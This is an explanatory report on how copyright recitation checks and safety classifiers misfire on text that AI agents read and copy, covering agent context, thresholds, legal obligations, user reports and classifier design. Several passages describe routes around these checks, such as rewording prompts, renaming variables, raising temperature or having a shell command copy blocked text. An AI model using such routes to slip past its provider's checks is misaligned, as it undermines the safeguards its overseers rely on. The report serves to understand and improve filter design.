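# Content filters that misfire on material AI agents read

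## What an agent reads, what it writes and where filters sit

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Companies that offer these models run automated checks around them. Some look for output that reproduces existing text, usually for copyright reasons. Others look for dangerous content, such as malware or laboratory methods that could help someone make a biological weapon. A content filter is any check outside the model that can stop or reroute a request or response because of its content.

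Many content filters were built for chat, where a person types a short request and the model writes an answer. Models now also work as agents, calling tools in a loop and reading the results until a task is complete. An agent reads far more than its user types, and it often has to reproduce parts of what it reads. Harmless material in a file or web page can therefore trigger a filter partway through a task, even though nobody asked for anything wrong.

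### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows this task through four turns. In the first, Claude Code sends the model this request, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the tool definitions, which give each tool's name and description. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that specifies an action, in this case running the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself, so Claude Code runs the tests and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation as a tool result. In the second turn, the model calls tools to read auth.ts and its test file, and Claude Code adds their contents to the conversation. In the third, the model calls tools to edit the code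 and rerun the tests, and all three now pass. In the fourth, the model writes a closing sentence without a tool call, which ends the loop.

The model does not retain the conversation between steps. At every step the program sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the new tool results, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. All the text sent to the model for one step is the context. According to Anthropic's account of how context builds up, whatever the model writes in one turn becomes part of the input to the next.

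Very little of that text comes from the user. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a similar job, a login bug in a file of the same name, and attaches an illustrative count of tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text) to each item. Grouped by who wrote the text, the counts up to the end of the task are:

| Who wrote it | What it is | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
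| The user, for this task | The request | 45 | 0.2% |
| The maker of the agent program | System prompt, details of the computer | 4,480 | 23% |
| Makers of tools and add-ons | Names and one-line descriptions | 570 | 3% |
| The user or colleagues, earlier | Files of standing instructions | 2,790 | 14% |
| The model, in earlier sessions | Notes to itself | 680 | 3% |
| Authors of the project's files, and other programs | File contents, search results, test and formatter output | 8,920 | 45% |
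| The model, in this session | Explanation, edits, summary | 2,200 | 11% |

The user typed about one token in 440. That proportion varies with the length of the files and the number of tools, but it would have to be many times larger before the user's words made up much of the context. Requests also repeat earlier material. On these figures, the first request carries about 7,900 tokens and the last about 19,300. If the model makes one tool call per request, the agent sends the contents of auth.ts eight times, although it opened the file once.

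Later in the same simulated session, the model hands some research to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. That context is 9,890 tokens long, of which 6,100 are files. The main model wrote a 120-token instruction that takes the place of the usual user request. The user typed none of the subagent's context for the task.

The labels on a message don't reliably show who wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the company's programming interface (API) puts tool results in messages with the role "user", though each result has its own block with a type that identifies it. A filter that checked only the role would mistake a web page returned by a tool for the user's own words. Anthropic's simulation also puts the tag "You typed this" on 620 tokens that enter the context when the user has typed only the short command /commit-push, which loads a page of stored instructions.

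### What a filter built for chat takes for granted

In chat, a filter's designer can assume that the input is the user's request and that the output is the model's own composition. A typed question about making a nerve agent is fair evidence of what the user wants. If the model writes out a chapter of a novel, the chapter probably came from its training data, because the model had no other source for it.

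Text that an agent reads counts as input, so a virus sample in a security team's folder reaches the filter in the same request as the instruction to tidy the folder. Text that the agent copies counts as output. Moving a function to another file, adding a licence to a project or changing one line in a long configuration file can all require the model to write out existing text, often the user's own. Because each step's output becomes input to the next, a filter can check the same licence file when the agent reads it, again when the agent writes it out, and again as history in every later request.

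Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how text the user doesn't see can trip a filter. Newer Claude models come with a safety classifier (a smaller model or other automatic scorer that looks for dangerous or forbidden content), and one of its categories covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic warns developers that the wording that triggers such a refusal can be in a system prompt, a stored skill or a tool description. One of its examples is a field named "reasoning" in a tool's input format. If that tool is in the agent's tool list, any user request could be blocked.

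### Thresholds and errors

A filter typically gives each item a score and acts when the score reaches a threshold. For a safety classifier the score stands for how likely the text is to be harmful; for a recitation check, the kind of filter that stops copied output, it could be the length of a match with existing text. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. The two rates have different denominators:

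- false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- false-negative rate = harmful items missed ÷ all harmful items

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful items but flag more harmless ones. Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter flags 9 of them along with 20 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate is 0.2% and its false-negative rate is 10%, but 20 of its 29 alarms, or 69%, are false. An agent's task may take dozens of requests, while a chat question takes one, so the same false-positive rate per request gives a higher rate per task.

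The provider decides where to set the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, described the model's safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and said that benign technical work would sometimes trigger them. These checks run on every request. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in the categories where it measures few false positives: biology, help with building competing AI models, and extraction of the model's reasoning. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals at that stage, which suggests that false positives are more common there, though Anthropic published no rate with the rule.

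### Three places for a check

A provider can check the context before the model writes anything. Stopping a harmful request at this point takes the least compute, and no dangerous text has yet left the system. But the filter has to decide from the context alone. An agent removing malware from a server and an agent improving that malware may have the same file in context, with only a few words of instruction to tell them apart. A check that ran only when the request arrived would also miss any pages the agent retrieved later. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic notes that one request can trigger several searches before a response comes back.

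The provider can instead check the output as it streams, piece by piece, from the model. The filter then checks the words that would reach the user and can cut them off partway. Anthropic tells developers to treat whatever arrived before the cut as incomplete and discard it. An agent's output may be cut off inside a tool call, and Bricken and colleagues point out that no program can parse half a tool call. A filter that receives only the output also cannot determine where the words came from. For example, the text of a licence is the same whether the model recited it from training or copied it from the user's disk.

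The last option is to filter the whole exchange. An exchange classifier scores the response together with the conversation that led to it, so in principle it can tell a harmful answer from a harmless answer about alarming material. To do this, it needs the full context, which for an agent includes all the files and tool results.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these checks fired. Anthropic distinguishes refusals that arrive before any output from those that arrive mid-stream, but an output check and an exchange classifier would both produce a mid-stream refusal.

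### Three failures under one name

When people complain that "the content filter" stopped their agent, they may mean any of three events, and the remedy depends on which.

Filters sometimes block output that copies existing material. Claude users then get the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that the message is not a judgement on whether the content is proper. It generally comes from efforts to prevent such copying, and Anthropic accepts that it also reaches people who didn't intend to copy anything. The name can mislead even people who work with these tools. In the thread *How to turn this off?* on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user who had attached a licence file reported this error. A reply blamed Claude's "content safety filters", but the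 user answered that this was no safety problem. Going by Anthropic's explanation, the user was probably right. Retrying sometimes helps because the model may phrase things differently. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's error messages says that the program re-sends the request once if the filter stops a response early enough.

In other cases a safety classifier blocks the conversation because of what it contains. In *Claude opus 4.7*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports a notice that a request violated Anthropic's usage policy when the task was to change a flag from true to false. That task is harmless, but the request would also have included the agent's instructions and any files it had opened. The trigger may well have been in that material, but we can't tell from a report of what the user asked for. Retrying usually doesn't help with this kind of block. Bricken and colleagues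 explain that the refused content is still in the conversation history, so the same request to the same model triggers the block again.

Finally, the API can reject a request before the model generates anything. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* assigns the code 400 to problems with a request's "format or content", and many of these have nothing to do with a content filter. According to Anthropic, until a recent update Claude Code passed on tools whose full names ran past 128 characters, and the API rejected every request that included one. Such names come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. To the user this looks much like a content filter's block, since every step fails because of text that nobody typed. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also set up a policy check that denies requests at this point. Claude Code does not retry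 a denied request on another model, because the denial concerns the content and would apply there too.

### A filter's refusal or the model's own

A model can also decline by itself. It reads the request, decides against it and writes a reply to that effect, and no filter takes part. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates the cases by the form in which they arrive:

| Type of refusal | What the developer's program receives | When it happens |
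|---|---|---|
| Streaming classifier refusal | A response with the stop reason "refusal" | A classifier detects a policy violation during streaming |
| Input and copyright validation | An error with a code in the 400s | The input fails a validation check |
| Refusal written by the model | Ordinary text | The model itself refuses |

Every successful response has a stop reason field, which records why the text ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* specifies that a classifier refusal arrives with code 200, the web's normal signal that a request went through, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. A copying block can instead arrive as an error. In *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, mccoyb's agent tried to write out that widely used software licence, and the message about blocked output came back under code 400 with the label "invalid request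 error", as if the user had sent something malformed. A developer therefore has to read the message to tell a copying block from an invalid request.

The line between classifier and model is less clear than the table implies. Anthropic briefly describes the stop reason "refusal" as Claude declining to respond, which does not distinguish the two, and Bricken and colleagues state that the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason. They direct developers to a second field, which names the policy category when a classifier was responsible. A named category such as "cyber" or "bio" points to a filter, and an ordinary reply explaining why the model will not help points to the model. But Anthropic also says that the category can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named areas, and then the response alone does not show whether a classifier or the model refused.

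## Recitation checks and agents that must copy text

A recitation check works only on strings of words, not on their meaning or the intent behind them. This makes it simple to build but also puts it in conflict with an agent whose task is to copy a file exactly.

### How a filter finds a copied passage

Comparing every answer with the full text of every document would take far too long, so matching systems cut text into short overlapping sequences of words. For example, the three-word sequences in "you may obtain a copy" are "you may obtain", "may obtain a" and "obtain a copy". A text of L words contains L − n + 1 sequences of n words. The filter's builder cuts up the protected text once, in advance, and stores the sequences in an index. The filter then cuts up the model's output in the same way and looks up each sequence in the index.

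One hit is weak evidence of copying, because people constantly reuse short phrases. Many hits in a row suggest a longer copy. If fifteen successive ten-word sequences are all in the index, the indexed text probably contains the whole 24-word passage they form. The filter acts when a run of hits exceeds a set length.

An index that records where each sequence occurs takes a great deal of space. The compact alternative, a Bloom filter, is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, a program runs it through several hash functions, formulas that each turn the sequence into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look a sequence up, the program computes the same positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the program never stored the sequence. If all of them are 1, it probably did, though other sequences may have set the same bits by coincidence.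 A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but occasionally signals one that isn't there. For N sequences and a tolerated false-positive rate p, the size and the best number of hash functions are:

- bits needed: m = −N ln p ÷ (ln 2)²
- hash functions: k = (m ÷ N) ln 2

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per sequence and seven hash functions, however long the sequences are. But it doesn't record where the sequences came from, so a check that names the web page or repository it matched must use a fuller index.

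*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind. It stored ten-token sequences from the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes. Models mostly memorise text that recurs, so the filter kept only repeated sequences, which took up 1.6 gigabytes. It checked every token as the model wrote, and if the next token would complete a stored sequence, the model had to choose another rather than stop. A six-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages word for word without the filter, and four with it.

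Ippolito and colleagues' figures also suggest how harmless text sets off such a filter. They counted how many reference answers to standard language tests contained at least one stored sequence. Among summaries of US Congressional bills, 88.6% did. Coincidence accounts for part of that, since with a 1% error rate, a text of 200 tokens has an 85% chance of at least one accidental hit. But 3% of all the sequences in those summaries were hits, three times the accidental rate, so roughly two thirds of the hits were real. The examples are names of statutes that a summary has to include, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. Ippolito and colleagues suggested leaving text that people may acceptably reproduce out of the index, such as Wikipedia and legal documents.

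The same filter misses copies with small changes. With its blocking option on, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake, but it did so once the researchers put the prompt in comment marks or gave the variables French names. An exact-match filter is a problem for agents because it blocks exact copies, and a user who asks an agent to move a file wants every character intact.

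### Thresholds that GitHub and Microsoft publish

In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions from a trial with nearly 300 employees for code that Copilot had seen in training. The search ignored spaces and line breaks, counted each punctuation mark as a word, and kept any overlap of at least 60 words. It found 473 suggestions, about one in 960. Removing near-repeats left 185, of which the researcher judged 41 to be recitations. The others included the prime numbers, long repetitive strings and code that nearly everyone would write the same way.

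Code the user had already written counted towards the 60 words, so a short suggestion could cross the threshold mainly because of text Copilot had read. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License (GPL), the most familiar text in the study, which it had seen more than 700,000 times.

In June 2022 GitHub gave developers the option to block suggestions of 150 characters or more, not counting spaces, that match public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub's current documentation still uses that figure. It says Copilot compares a suggestion and "the surrounding code of about 150 characters" with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, which is refreshed every few months. GitHub says under 1% of suggestions match. Because the comparison includes surrounding code, code the model has read can contribute to a match.

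Microsoft offers a similar filter to companies that run AI models on its Azure cloud. According to its documentation, the limit is 200 characters for news articles, 11 words for song lyrics, and 40 characters of anecdote or creative description for recipes, though a plain list of ingredients may pass. The code index ends at 6 April 2023, so the filter cannot recognise newer code. Microsoft makes exceptions for works that are out of copyright but lists none for text the user supplied.

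### What Google and Anthropic do not disclose

When Google's check stops a Gemini model's response, the response ends with the finish reason RECITATION. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* defines this as a stop because the content "potentially contains copyright violations". Other Google Cloud documentation attributes the stop to "unauthorized citations". The wording is weaker in the message that comes with a stopped response, which refers to material that "resembles existing copyrighted works". A program that compares strings can detect resemblance, but it cannot determine whether somebody had permission to quote, let alone whether a court would find infringement.

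Google does not publish how long a match must be to trigger a stop or which texts it checks against. A reply on its developer forum, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, attributes the stops to output that resembles copyrighted sources in the model's training data. It recommends a more distinctive prompt and a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random. Another reply, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, gives similar advice and adds that developers cannot bypass the check. A higher temperature might get an essay past the check, but it would make a transcription inaccurate.

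Anthropic discloses even less. Its help page on "Output blocked by content filtering policy" explains the purpose of the check but gives no method, threshold or list of protected works. The page warns that Anthropic may suspend the accounts of people who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted content. An agent that retries a blocked step could resemble one of these people, and Anthropic does not explain how it would tell them apart. Neither company discloses whether its check discounts text that was already in the context.

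### Lawsuits, undertakings and indemnities

Copyright law gives the companies good reason to keep these checks strict. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, attaching a list of 500 songs to their complaint. They later asked the court to order Anthropic, among other things, to "maintain its already-implemented guardrails" against reproducing lyrics. The two sides agreed on that point, and Judge Eumi Lee signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025.

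The order requires Anthropic to keep its guardrails on current models and products, and to apply consistent guardrails on "text input and output" to every new model and product. Anthropic may change the guardrails, but not in ways that "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". While the case lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic of output that reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in writing, either giving a plan and a date or stating plainly that it will not act. The publishers can bring the matter back to the court on an expedited schedule. Anthropic admitted no liability.

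The order does not describe the guardrails, so it does not show whether the "Output blocked" check is one of them, though its purpose fits. If it is, Anthropic has a legal reason to be slow to loosen it. The notice procedure covers any output that reproduces the publishers' lyrics, including lyrics that an agent found in the user's own file. But the order does not require Anthropic to block the GPL, a software licence whose authors want people to copy it. If a user cannot add a software licence to a project, the cause is probably a filter built for songs and books.

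The agreement settled only the part of the request that concerned Claude's output, and the court denied the rest, which concerned training (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Output is still in dispute. In March 2026 the publishers asked for a ruling that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both in training and in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing in late October, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Text that an agent copies from a file would be another category.

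European rules are narrower. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits the companies that sign it to "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to prevent models from reproducing protected "training content" in an infringing way. Text that a user gives an agent is not training content just because the agent reads it. A company could therefore let an agent copy from the user's disk and still keep this commitment, provided it could tell which words came from the disk.

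The other legal pressure comes from contracts, because some vendors promise to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output only if a filter is on. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the terms for OpenAI models on Azure. An application that generates text must run the protected-text filter in blocking mode. One that generates code may instead let matches through with a note of their source, but the customer must then comply with any licence the note cites. Microsoft also offers a filter that runs alongside the output and flags problems afterwards, which would interrupt an agent less often, but the commitment doesn't cover text that this filter flags.

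A developer who turns off a text filter to avoid false alarms therefore also loses legal protection. For GitHub's products, the same terms require either the Block setting or compliance with cited licences. Microsoft's training page *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* is stricter and mentions only Block, which may be one reason cautious companies choose that setting.

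### Why an agent has to copy

Coding agents commonly change a file with an edit tool that requires the model to write out both the passage to replace and its replacement. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the old passage goes into an argument named old_string. A user's *Incident Report* complains that the agent kept omitting this and other required arguments from its calls. That fault is different from a recitation check misfiring, but it confirms that the tool cannot work unless the model quotes existing text. If the agent replaces the whole file instead, the model has to write out every line, including the unchanged ones.

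Document extraction consists entirely of copying. *Encountering the finishReason*, a thread on another Google forum, describes recitation as "the functional goal of this specific agent". Translation involves less copying, but names, code samples and quotations often have to stay unchanged. Where an official translation already exists, as it does for EU legislation, a good new one will also closely resemble it.

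Take a small edit as an example. A company asks its agent to change the year in a copyright notice from 2025 to 2026. The line sits at the top of a source file, above the standard notice of the Apache 2.0 licence, which appears in a vast number of public files. The standard notice has 78 words, or about 440 characters without spaces. Cut into ten-word sequences, it gives 69, and a filter with public code in its index would find all 69 in a row. Whether the edit trips the filter depends on how the agent goes about it. With a threshold of 150 characters:

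| How the agent changes the year | Licence notice in the model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit tool, quoting only the line with the year | None | Passes, unless the filter counts neighbouring text |
| Edit tool, quoting the line and the notice below it | About 440 characters, twice | Stops |
| Writing the whole file again | About 440 characters, once | Stops |
| A shell command that replaces 2025 with 2026 | None | Passes |

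All four routes leave the same file on disk. An agent may have good reason to take the second, since many edit tools reject a quotation that occurs more than once in the file, so the model adds nearby lines to make it unique. Even the first route is not entirely safe under Copilot's rule, because the comparison includes the surrounding code. In the last route, a program copies the text, so the model never writes it. Developers who control their agent's instructions can instruct it to use this route, but that doesn't help with extraction or translation, where the model's task is to write the text.

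The licence requires the notice to be in the file. Open-source licences usually oblige people who pass the code on to keep such notices, so the filter would be blocking a copy that the copyright holder asked for.

### Gemini stops on documents that users supplied

The clearest evidence that read text can set off a recitation check comes from reports about Gemini, because in these the model had demonstrably been given the text. In June 2026 a developer named Daniel, in *finishReason*, described a legal assistant that analyses contracts, leases and police or court reports uploaded by its users. RECITATION stops were cutting off its answers increasingly often. In one case the prompt was 255,707 tokens long, much of it uploaded documents, and the model had written 347 tokens when the check fired. Daniel did not identify the matching text, but it must have been in roughly the first 250 words of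 the answer. Contracts consist largely of clauses that also appear in thousands of published contracts, so a standard clause probably triggered the check, for the same reason that summaries of bills triggered the filter that Ippolito and colleagues built.

*Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* includes logs from 18 June 2026, when a user's audit program sent Gemini batches of up to 500 accounting entries to label. One batch came back empty with the finish reason RECITATION, as did two retries. The program split the batch in half, and one half failed three times. It split that half again, and both quarters failed three times each. These twelve requests used about 424,000 input tokens in under eight minutes and returned no output.

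Other batches went through with the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't have been the trigger. Both quarters failed, so no single entry can have been responsible either. The model had read the entries in uploaded files, but they were bookkeeping records, and nothing in the log indicates what published work they resembled.

*Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* (undated) describes the case closest to how an agent works. The user asked questions about personal documents, and Gemini's File Search tool fetched the relevant passages. The same prompt failed every time. The user had typed 24 tokens, the tool accounted for 162, and the model had used 584 on reasoning. These account for all 770 tokens recorded, so none went to an answer. The text belonged to the user, who was only querying and summarizing it.

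The developers in *Encountering the finishReason* also held the rights to every document they were extracting. They said so in the prompt and described the job as character recognition, but the stops continued, some with a link to a web page where the same text appeared. This fits how a matching filter works, since it can find the text on the web but cannot determine who holds the rights.

Recitation checks can also stop a model from copying public documents. The user in *RECITATION just started out the blue* had extracted text from about 24,000 PDF files without trouble, 3,000 of them on the previous day. The next day, the check stopped many requests involving documents that anyone can download from the US Food and Drug Administration's website. It cited as the source a patent application that the user had never touched. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. The user had not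 changed the prompt in a long time, so either these documents differed from the earlier ones or Google had altered something on its side. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a long thread about models of the same period, another user was sorting information from job advertisements and put the failure rate at about 95%. Here too the text was in the prompt, and the cited sources were websites that carried the same advertisements.

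Gemini also stops when the prompt contains no document to copy from. In the same thread, people report stops when they asked for the numbers from 1 to 100 in words, or for a list of 30 cities. Those answers came from the model itself and are much like the "standard inventories" that GitHub's researcher had discarded as uninteresting three years before. One participant found that streaming a response triggered far fewer stops than requesting it all at once. If that is right, the outcome depends partly on how much text the check processes at a time.

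### Claude and the software licences

Most of the Claude reports concern licences, and in most of them the model was probably writing from memory. The most instructive is mccoyb's attempt to add the GPL in September 2025, because it came close to a controlled comparison. Claude Code first tried to download the licence, but the website returned a "too many requests" error. It then began to write the licence without having read it, and the filter blocked it. When mccoyb pasted the whole licence into the prompt, Claude Code wrote out the same text without difficulty. Anthropic's check may make allowance for text that is already in the context, or it may fire inconsistently. A single success isn't enough to tell which.

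The Cursor user who had attached a licence file got the same error in January 2026, while using Claude Opus 4.5 on several unrelated projects. The user noticed that it occurred when the agent was trying to write text that would have been more sensible to copy from elsewhere, such as a licence. This suggests that the agent was writing the text from memory, though the thread *How to turn this off?* does not establish whether it had opened the licence file first. Cursor's staff confirmed that the error came from Anthropic, not Cursor.

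In May 2026, freedomben reported in *Tell HN* that Claude had failed to add version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), a relative of the GPL for software that runs on servers, to three separate projects. The same message appeared four times. Nothing in the report indicates that Claude had read a copy of the licence, so the report is evidence of a block on recitation from memory. It doesn't show that Claude would stop if it had to edit or move an AGPL file already in the project.

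The following month, a Reddit user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the exact text of thirteen licences, again from memory. According to a summary by gentic.news, eight failed, including the GPL, the AGPL and Apache 2.0, while MIT, two BSD licences and two others passed. The results suggest that length matters. The five licences that passed take up a few paragraphs each and the eight that failed are much longer, which is what a threshold on the length of a match would produce. The test included no texts of intermediate length, so it cannot locate the threshold. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* reproduces the opening of the user's post, which suggests that Anthropic may block licences that prevent commercial use. That explanation fits the results less well, because Apache 2.0 allows commercial use freely and the GPL allows it on conditions.

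One report does involve text that Claude had read. In the undated *Claude's Filters Are a Bit Over The Top*, a student preparing for the exam for Security+, a computer security qualification, had Claude Code transcribe screenshots of a textbook into a study guide, and a filter blocked it. The student blamed the security vocabulary, and a safety classifier may indeed have been responsible. A recitation check could also have caused the block, since the output was text from a commercial textbook. The block went away when the extracted text went straight to a file instead of through the chat. The student concluded that the filter does not check what an agent writes to files, but that can't be generally true, because mccoyb's block came while Claude Code was creating a file. More likely, an ordinary program was now moving the text, as in the shell command that changes the year.

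### Copilot's agent records matches and carries on

GitHub has taken a different course with its own Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks in the background. GitHub announced in February 2026 that the agent does not support Block mode (*Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026), so it keeps going even if an organisation has chosen Block. When it writes code that matches a public repository, the session log highlights the code and links to the original so that the user can see which licence may apply.

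This keeps the matching without the false stop, but the customer has to read the log after the code is already in the project. GitHub illustrates its logs with fizz buzz, a beginner's exercise that many people have solved in nearly the same way. The matches carry different licences, and some have none. A person can see at once that such a match is trivial, but a long task may produce many of them. In its terms, Microsoft still expects customers who rely on notes instead of blocking to comply with each cited licence. The arrangement also covers only GitHub's own matching. If the company that supplies an agent's model runs its own recitation check, that check can still halt the work, as it did for the Cursor user.

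## How safety classifiers score a conversation

A safety classifier is a language model, or a small add-on to one, that has learned from labelled examples to separate dangerous text from harmless text. It can't work by searching an index of existing text, as a recitation check does, because dangerous help can take any wording. How it scores a log file or a web page depends largely on the examples it learned from.

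### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's classifiers start from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. It allows high-school chemistry, lists of common medicines and the properties of household chemicals, and it blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier refuses too much ordinary chemistry.

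A language model without safety training then writes requests across the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translates and paraphrases these examples and varies the system prompts so that the classifier doesn't learn a single style. It also adds attacks written by a model and a pool of harmless text collected from contractors rather than real users.

The 2025 design used two classifiers, both made by training an existing language model further on these examples. The input classifier scored the entire prompt. The output classifier scored the answer alone, while the model was still writing it. After every token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and training pulled each of these estimates towards the label of the whole answer:

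- loss = λ × (next-token prediction loss) + the sum, over every token t, of the error between the label and the estimate after token t

The first term keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets that term's weight. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. It can't undo a stop, so the highest estimate anywhere in an answer determines whether the answer is stopped. Long answers, such as those an agent produces when it rewrites a file, give the estimate more chances to cross the threshold.

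### Thresholds and the safety margin

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three fixed limits on false positives, all measured on chat material. Two limits used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The system could flag at most 5% of WildChat's single-turn queries and raise the refusal rate in its longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. The third limit used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

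The choice of threshold matters a great deal. An early prototype, which put resisting attacks ahead of almost everything else, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It blocked 95% of a set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. False positives rose more on questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues also ran tests with human attackers in a chatbot setting, and left other uses as an open question.

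A provider can also make a classifier oversensitive on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. The same announcement introduced a new classifier that flags more harmless requests during the kind of routine coding and debugging that coding agents do.

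Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. Log analysis, malware reverse engineering and questions about historical vulnerabilities count as benign. The classifiers aren't intended to block these, but may still do so because of the safety margin. The next category, "low-risk dual use", covers work that could serve attackers but mostly helps defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of this work, although it doesn't consider the category highly concerning.

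The margin for biology was wider still. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" switched the conversation to a weaker model the day after launch. The question soon got a normal answer, and Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier. For the newer Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide cybersecurity margin. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

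### Scoring the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the 2025 design, which replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier because a request and an answer can each look harmless alone. The exchange classifier scores the prompt first. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. The old input classifier could score exchanges this way without special training. Because the classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, an alarming file in the context can still stop an agent's task, whatever the model would have done with the file.

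The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, and it increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute in two steps.

The first was a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more computing. An alarm at the first stage only triggers the second, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without the user noticing. The first classifier used about a third as much computing per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses one unit of computing per exchange, 100 exchanges take about 33 + 10 = 43 units instead of 100. With newer models and better engineering, the whole system used less than a fifth as much computing as the single exchange classifier.

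The second step was to replace the cheap classifier with a probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

- raw score at token t: z = w · a + b, where a is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant
- estimated probability of harm: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

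Because a single odd word could produce a high score by accident, the team averages the raw score over 16 tokens during training, and the system keeps a moving average in use. Training also heavily penalises confident alarms on harmless text, since one alarm blocks everything that follows. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

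In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

- final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of it and the system flagged 0.05%, so only about one in 110 of the suspicious exchanges ended in a flag. Their comparison of four designs gives these figures:

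| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then costly classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

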